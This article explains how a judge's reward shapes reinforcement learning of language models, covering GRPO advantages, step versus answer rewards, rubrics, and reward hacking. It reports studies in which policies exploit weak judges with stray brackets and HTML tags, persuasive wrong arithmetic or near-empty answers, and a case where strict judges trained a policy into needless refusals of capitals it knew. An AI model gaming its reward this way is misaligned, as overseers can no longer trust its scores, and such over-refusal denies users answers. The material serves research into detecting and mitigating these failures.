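# Rewarding answers or rewarding reasoning: how the detail of a judge's reward shapes reinforcement learning in language models

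## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly attempts a task, receives a numerical rating for each attempt, and changes so that highly rated attempts become more likely. When the system is a language model, an attempt is a piece of text, such as a solution to a math problem or an answer to a medical question. The rating is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

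The reward can come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarisation, question answering and general assistance among the tasks that developers had trained this way. Mathematics and programming often allow a simpler, verifiable reward, for which a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Many tasks have no such check, and for these a language model can act as the judge, either by following written grading instructions or by being trained to grade.

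A judge can give an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or result, or a process reward, which depends on the reasoning that led there. Two identical copies of a policy can learn different habits from these rewards because of the arithmetic that turns the judge's verdict into a training update.

### From sampled responses to an update

In each round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. The responses differ because the policy picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly at random. The judge scores every response, and a short calculation turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than some baseline. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters, and the next round starts with the adjusted policy. For example, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 responses per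 prompt from a 7-billion-parameter policy and used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to score them.

The baseline is there because a raw score means little alone. A reward of 0.6 is good news on a question where the policy usually earns 0.3 and bad news where it usually earns 0.9. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict the usual reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on judges, drops that network and uses the average of the group. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write its advantage as

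$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu_G$ is the mean reward of the $G$ responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Shen and colleagues divide by $G$ when they compute the standard deviation. Some software divides by $G-1$, which shrinks every advantage a little and leaves signs and order alone. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so that a group with identical rewards does not cause a division by zero; such a group gives the policy nothing to learn from the reward.

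*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier on every token of the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in their context, and a negative one makes them less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy.

Because the calculation is relative, the best of sixteen bad answers still earns a positive advantage. Multiplying every score by ten also leaves the advantages unchanged. If a judge gives four nearly equal answers 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81, the formula returns −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same values it would return for two failures and two clean successes. If the 0.01 difference is noise in the judge, that noise affects training as strongly as a real difference between failure and success would.

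Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each question gets. If one response in eight is correct under a pass-or-fail reward, the correct response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness, and reports a proposal to leave the division out. Without the division, however, questions the policy rarely solves count for less, and a rare success on a hard question may be the most useful response in the batch.

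### What "granularity" refers to

Researchers mean different things by the granularity of a reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, use the term for whether the judge evaluates the whole response or each step separately. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use it for where the reward is applied, which can be at the end of the response, at the end of each reasoning step, or at every token. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, ran a "reward-granularity" ablation that compared a yes-or-no reward, a continuous score, and a continuous score with step scores added.

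A designer must decide at least three things: what the judge reads, where in the response to apply the reward, and how many grades or separate criteria the verdict contains. These decisions are largely independent. For example, a judge can read every step of a solution and return one verdict on the whole, or read only the final answer and grade it out of ten.

SeekJudge is a working example of a judge that reads finely and pays coarsely. It grades agents that operate a computer through its screen, where one attempt can run to dozens of actions. The judge assigns each action to one of nine classes and scores the whole attempt on seven dimensions, from 0 to 100. A small regression model then compresses the seven dimensions into one score, fixed values replace the step classes, and the reward becomes

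$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

that is, the score for the whole attempt plus twice the average step score. GRPO turns this one number into one advantage and applies it to every step. A harmful click and a useful click in the same attempt therefore receive the same push, even though the judge told them apart.

In the ablation on presentation-program tasks, policies trained on the yes-or-no verdict succeeded on 35.9% of test tasks. The continuous score gave 33.6%, and adding the average step score gave 38.8%. Repeated runs in that project had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the step score seems to help in this one setting, but the gap between the yes-or-no and continuous scores is too small to interpret.

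### Four solutions to one problem

To see what each choice does, suppose the policy writes four solutions to one problem, each with four steps. Solution A has the right answer and four sound steps. B also has the right answer, but only two of its steps are sound, so the answer came from luck or from errors that cancelled out. C has one mistake, which makes its answer wrong. D is wrong throughout.

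One judge pays for the final answer alone. Another judge pays the share of sound steps and ignores the answer.

| Solution | Final answer | Sound steps | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Reward for the share of sound steps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 of 4 | 1 | +1 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| B | right | 2 of 4 | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| C | wrong | 3 of 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | +0.51 |
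| D | wrong | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.00 | −1.52 |

The answer rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the even split in the fifth column. The step rewards have a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. The answer reward trains the policy to write more like B, which has the right answer, and less like C, which has a wrong one, while the step reward has the opposite effect.

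Both judges report accurately on what they were supposed to grade, yet the two policies move in opposite directions on half the group. The rewards differ in what the judge read and counted, but both give each solution a single number. Under the step reward, B's two sound steps therefore lose probability together with its two bad ones.

Rewarding each step changes the numbers again. The textbook describes a version of GRPO in which a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end of the solution. If each sound step in the four solutions gets a reward of 1 and each unsound step gets 0, normalising all sixteen rewards together turns them into about +0.88 and −1.13. If C's only mistake is in its last step, its four steps have advantages of +1.51, +0.63, −0.25 and −1.13. Training then reinforces the opening of C and suppresses its ending, which seems sensible,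 but the third step was sound and gets a negative value because of the mistake that follows it.

It is also possible to keep a single verdict on the whole attempt and spread it unevenly over the steps. Gandhi and colleagues do this with DRACO. Their judge scores a finished attempt once against a list of criteria, and for each criterion it names the steps that decided the matter. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the fraction of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed. When the attempt as a whole has a positive advantage, step $j$ gets weight $w_j = Q_j$; when the advantage is negative, it gets $w_j = 1 - Q_j$. The advantage of the step is

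$$a_j = \hat{A}_i \cdot \frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps together. The total push on the attempt stays what plain GRPO would have given it, and no step moves against the overall verdict.

If the steps are equal in length and the judge correctly identifies the sound ones, this rule changes B's advantage under the answer rewards in the table from +1 on every step to +2 on each of its two sound steps and zero on the other two. C's advantage changes from −1 on every step to −4 on its one mistake and zero on its three sound steps. The answers still determine how the solutions rank, but training no longer reinforces B's errors or penalizes C's sound steps.

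How much it helps to spread the advantage over steps depends on the judge's criteria. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter policy on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates through code. With criteria that the judge rewrote during training, this method raised the success rate on the standard test from 82.1% to 85.3%. With a fixed list of criteria, it raised the rate on the standard test from 81.1% to 81.9% and lowered the rate on a harder test from 60.5% to 59.4%.

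### Rewards with several criteria

Open-ended answers usually have more than one quality worth paying for. A rubric is a written list of criteria with weights, and a rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge finds satisfied. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues,

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The denominator keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, whether the rubric has seven items or twenty. With one criterion, "the answer matches the key", the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

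Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which pays for each desired property that is present and for each fault that is absent:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds.

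A rubric has the judge return a verdict on each criterion, but GRPO still receives only their weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one of each, a response that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. A response that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three gets the same score. Training therefore doesn't favor the first response, although the rubric's writer presumably would.

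Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge combine the criteria by reading the whole rubric and returning one rating from 1 to 10. This removes the fixed relative weights of the criteria, but it also makes the reward harder to inspect, since nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

### Reward hacking

Every one of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a proxy can mislead. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

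$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress on the proxy and is a step backwards on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so a reward can be incomplete without being hackable. But Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Language models choose their tokens at random, so in practice any useful judge is hackable in this sense. Whether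 training finds a way to exploit the judge is an empirical question, because the definition only concerns whether one exists. Experimenters often use "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean that a measured reward rises without any matching improvement.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed pass-or-fail rewards from a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then $p(1-q)$ of all responses are correct. If training raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 and $q$ from 0.20 to 0.40, the average reward rises by 0.10, but the share of correct responses falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In their idealised model of training, reward rises while correctness falls exactly when $p$ grows and $1-q$, the correct share of accepted responses, shrinks by a larger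 factor.

Moya and colleagues proved that training logs alone cannot guarantee that anyone will notice when a checker accepts wrong responses. The checker can return the same verdicts when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong. The rewards, the updates and the rest of the record are then the same too, so no monitor that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart. This is a worst-case result, because it allows for every assignment of right and wrong that fits the checker's verdicts. A person who knows some mathematics can rule out many of those assignments, but only by adding information about correctness from outside the record, which the proof shows is necessary.

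A judge kept out of training can supply this information. The method goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as a stand-in for human opinion. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained policies against the proxies. Because the gold model never supplied the training reward, its score showed whether optimisation was improving the responses. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

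In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far a policy had moved from its starting point. The achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. The safe distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many extend it by roughly 4.6 units. They tested this by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy instead of running GRPO, so the exact law may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

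Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same responses twice, once with the judge that supplied the training reward (the proxy score) and once with a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training (the reference score). Both used the same rubric and formula, so any gap between the two scores came from differences in the verdicts. The panel can make mistakes. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

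This comparison shows when a policy is exploiting the judge's errors. For example, a criterion may ask for a diagnosis and the reason for it, but a weak judge may give credit for the diagnosis alone. The policy then learns to leave out reasons. A more accurate judge applying the same criterion would not give credit.

Rescoring answers with a stronger judge that uses the same rubric does not catch a policy that exploits gaps in the rubric. If no criterion mentions length or false statements, a policy can satisfy more criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Every verdict may still be correct, so the stronger judge will agree with the weaker one, and the proxy and reference scores will rise together. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses without any rubric. In their experiments, judges with the rubric preferred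 the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when a strong judge had supplied the reward.

The same distinction applies to the four solutions. If a judge of final answers marks C as correct, it has made an error that a better judge would fix. Giving B full marks is not an error, because B's answer is right and the judge grades only the answer, not the steps.

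## Paying only for the final answer, with a language model as judge

A judge that grades final answers can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Either mistake distorts training, but does more harm if the policy carries it over to questions the judge never graded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this carryover in 814 training runs, in which two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know".

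### Teaching a policy when to abstain

An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. A policy that is right with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $p$ for answering, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half. Each run trained the policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open). Yue and Vance tested the trained policy on about 750 other questions. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence kept the policy close to its untrained version.

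Five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters received the question and the proposed answer, but no reference answer, and returned a probability that the proposed answer was correct. For comparison, some policies trained with an ordinary answer key, some with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a much stronger judge, and some with a small judge that had the correct answer in its prompt. Yue and Vance call the answer key and all the judges "graders".

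A threshold turns the judge's probability into a verdict. With the default threshold of 0.5, the judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% of the untrained Llama's answers on PopQA, including about half of the wrong ones. Llama then learned to answer nearly every question. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also tried an intermediate setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

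Strictness has an unavoidable cost. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones, however much it knows. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right. At the strictest setting the Qwen judge accepted 37% of answers, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right ones, and it actually rejected 56%. By this measure it was an excellent judge. The damage came from which right answers it rejected.

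### Verdicts on single answers

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy tended to memorise that answer for that question. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

A grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers gave the same result. A hash function selected these answers, so the policy had no rule to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

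Policies trained with correct verdicts from the answer key learned almost as little about which of their own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a baseline that needs no training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and counted it as abstaining where the fewest samples agreed, on the same share of questions as the trained policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

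An average could hide new knowledge if new mistakes cancelled it out, so Yue and Vance also tracked individual questions. Training with the answer key turned about 1.5 answers in a hundred from wrong to right and 1.3 from right to wrong. Some answers change under any grader, even one with no access to correct answers. After subtracting those changes, the grader's knowledge contributed 0.4 answers in a hundred for the answer key, 0.8 for Sonnet and 1.2 for the judge that saw the correct answer.

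Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and that the grader is absent when the policy answers a new question. The policy must then rely on its own confidence and on anything it learned about kinds of questions or forms of answers. For example, when a grader rewarded long answers, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

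### The capitals of former states

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of these correctly before training, but the Qwen judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers at its strictest setting. The cause was the high threshold rather than a lack of knowledge. The judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96, which was below the threshold of 0.982.

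Yue and Vance then tested the policies on 270 former states and 65 present-day states, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 and to 1% of the 65. The loss grew with the judge's strictness:

| Threshold of the Qwen judge | Answers it accepts | Wrong answers it pays for | Llama's wrong answers on new questions | Llama's abstentions on new questions | Known former-state capitals Llama refuses |
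|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 80% | 49% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 (as many as the answer key) | 64% | 18% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 6% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 2% | under 1% | 61% | 98% |

The second row is the troubling one because a developer could reasonably choose that threshold, which cuts wrong answers to a third and lowers the overall score by less than one point. However, refusals of former-state capitals at that threshold ranged from 10% to 68% across runs.

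Part of the loss comes from strictness alone. Yue and Vance trained other policies with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, often enough to produce the same rate of abstention. After this training, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%, compared with 98% and 82% under the strict Qwen judge.

To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of rejections copied from a judge, changing only the verdicts on those twelve. With the list copied from the Qwen judge at the 0.80 threshold, Llama refused 5% of questions about the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Each version had three runs, with ranges of 0–13% and 79–100%. Overall abstention was 6–8% in both versions, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have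 missed the difference.

With a stricter list copied from a judge built on Mistral-Nemo, rejecting four of the twelve raised Llama's refusal rate from 31% to 85%, and rejecting all twelve raised it to 97%.

The policies also separated former from present-day states more sharply than their judges did. A judge built on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy trained with this judge had refusal rates of 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones. It came close to refusing all questions about former states and answering all the others, so it refused to give many former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted and gave many present-day ones that its judge would have rejected.

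When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" from Llama's answers, it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. Training had changed how often Llama answered but left most of its knowledge of the capitals intact.

The effect also appeared in a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?" On fresh questions of this kind, Llama policies trained by the strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Both categories come from PopQA, though. Yue and Vance trained no policies on open-ended requests, because the judges' mistaken rejections there did not cluster by category.

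An answer key can cause similar harm if it rejects right answers. On NQ-open, the key recognised only a few short reference strings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

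Yue and Vance compared grading errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for the arbitrary wrong answers, 0.09 for wrong answers that one judge rewarded, and 0.67 for rewards for long answers. It was 0.77 to 0.87 when rejections were concentrated on eight recognisable kinds of questions, but only 0.04 when they fell on a random half of the questions of every kind. A direct test did not support the idea that wrongful rejections carry over better than wrongful acceptances because they are more predictable. Carry-over seems to depend on whether the policy can recognise the pattern from the question or from the form of its own answer.

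### Replacing the judge with a vote

To guard against a single judge's blind spot, Yue and Vance built a panel that accepted an answer when at least three of its five judges did, and made it as strict as the single judges. The panel separated right from wrong answers better than any of its members, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The resulting policies refused to answer questions about 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

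A vote cancels errors that judges make independently, but these judges doubted the same answers despite coming from different developers. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A more lenient panel rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with it, so the failure applies to strict panels.

A vote among the policy's own answers worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method needs no judge, and the policy receives no outside opinion about any category.

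This reward scored an average of 0.2 points below the true answer key across six combinations of policy and dataset, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The Qwen policy refused questions about 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused questions about 11%.

The method fails when most of a policy's samples agree on a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote often rewarded wrong answers. Qwen scored 3.4 points lower when trained on its votes than when trained with the answer key. In two earlier runs, a stricter requirement of 27 matching samples had removed this gap, so some labelled questions are needed to choose the requirement. A better judge can still raise scores further. Policies trained with Sonnet as judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their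 own votes, and kept the capitals.

### Exploiting a weak judge

The policies that gave up former-state capitals were following their judge's verdicts and earned no undeserved reward, so this was not reward hacking.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did produce reward hacking in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the true answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer. It wrote a one-sentence assessment and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy received this score, rescaled to 0 to 2, along with separate rewards for correct formatting.

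With nothing to restrain the policy, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags, which misled the judge. The table gives final test accuracy for two sizes of policy. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the smaller policy and 37.5% for the larger.

| Source of the correctness reward | Policy | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
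|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. Gradient regularization instead penalises steepness. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

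where $\nabla J(\phi)$ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the reward changes as the parameters change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy is free to move a long way, but the penalty steers it towards regions where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward.

The idea is that two responses with nearly the same meaning should deserve nearly the same reward. If a few stray brackets raise the judge's score sharply, one of the two scores is probably wrong. Ackermann and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the judge's extra error in predicting which of two responses is better:

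$$\text{extra error} \;\geq\; 2\,\bigl(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2 P$$

Here $P$ is the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but receive rewards more than $K$ apart. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $K$ must exceed $L\delta$. When the policy produces such pairs more often, the judge is necessarily less accurate on its responses.

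In practice, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. The extra step adds little time, because most of the training time is spent generating the responses.

With the judge's reward, gradient regularization raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 20.7% to 41.0%. Training with the answer key and no regularization reached 52.1%, so the method recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using the judge. The argument that small gradients lead to fewer misjudged pairs also assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. And a judge can be wrong consistently over a broad region, which leaves no steep peak to avoid. This may well be true of a judge that rejects a whole category of right answers, so gradient regularization might do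 little for the former-state capitals.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Policies can also exploit a judge with ordinary-looking solutions, which are harder to notice than the brackets and tags. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K with judges that saw no reference answer. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82 out of 1.

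Training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of its test answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, but its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Late in training, Qwen judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of this policy's wrong answers. Wang also trained with true correctness as the reward, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller policy no detectable gain. The smaller policy's failure to improve under a judge is therefore weak evidence against the judge, but its declines under weak judges are stronger evidence, because its accuracy held steady with the true reward.

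These wrong answers appeared on problems outside the training set, whereas the wrong answers in Yue and Vance's runs mostly did not spread to other questions. One reason may be that a persuasive way of writing out a calculation works on any arithmetic problem, while a wrong capital fits only one question. Another may be that Wang used no KL penalty. When Yue and Vance dropped theirs and trained Llama with a lenient judge, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two runs, so their finding that single wrong answers do not spread depends on the penalty.

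Panels of judges can also accept wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model judge its own GSM8K answers and learn from those verdicts, in a format that suppressed written reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The judges' errors overlapped, as they did with the former-state capitals. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading the policy's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%.

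Showing the judge a reference answer helps with factual mistakes, but it does not make the judge safe to train against. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges sometimes accept responses with no real content, even when given the correct answer. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed into very short responses that its judge kept rewarding.

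*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why developers still want such judges. Programs that compare answers with a key rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format differed. Adding an off-the-shelf judge to recheck the rejected answers raised a policy's average score on math benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning that judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy learned to get rewards from it with near-empty or meaningless responses. After about 450 iterations the judge's rewards diverged from those of a reference judge, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed.

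## Right answers with wrong reasoning in mathematics

Grading school mathematics with an answer key rarely rewards a wrong answer, but it gives full reward to bad reasoning that ends in the right number, as with solution B in the earlier example. This reward could still improve reasoning, because sound steps usually lead to right answers. The policy could also learn shortcuts from it.

### Training on right answers or on human solutions

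*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

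The purest outcome-based policy started with five worked examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. This method, called expert iteration, is older than GRPO and discards wrong solutions instead of giving them a negative advantage. The purest process-based policy learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, without reinforcement learning.

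Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution will reach the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Either model could supply the training reward or choose among 96 solutions at test time.

| Training | How the test solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
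|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

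The first two policies gave about the same number of right answers, but the one trained only on right answers had far more faulty steps behind them. The trace error measurements are noisy. The 19.8% figure is an average over raters, and would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Some faults are also mild. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

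In the last three rows, where policies started from human solutions and a reward model chose the test solution, trace error was between 3.4% and 3.8% whichever reward was used in training. These results complicate the usual reading of this experiment, that rewarding answers produces bad reasoning. The reward mattered much more for policies that started from five examples, where rewarding ORM scores instead of right answers cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

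A reward model trained on final answers (an ORM) can also improve the reasoning steps, apparently because it learns to judge them. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They think this is because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

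### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for judging steps, but they tested selection among samples, not reinforcement learning. They used a model based on GPT-4 to write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and a reward model to pick the one it scored highest, without training the first model on those scores.

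Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on about 800,000 human labels on steps, and it scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. The solutions it chose had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The model trained on a large PRM's labels for steps was best at choosing solutions, followed by the one trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions, and then the one trained on labels from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong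 reasoning, which the answer check marks as correct.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and the similar final-answer errors in the earlier work to the amount of data, since their own curves show little difference when there are few step labels. Neither finding shows what happens in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit its reward model. Lightman and colleagues also graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% figure does not measure how often the reasoning was sound.

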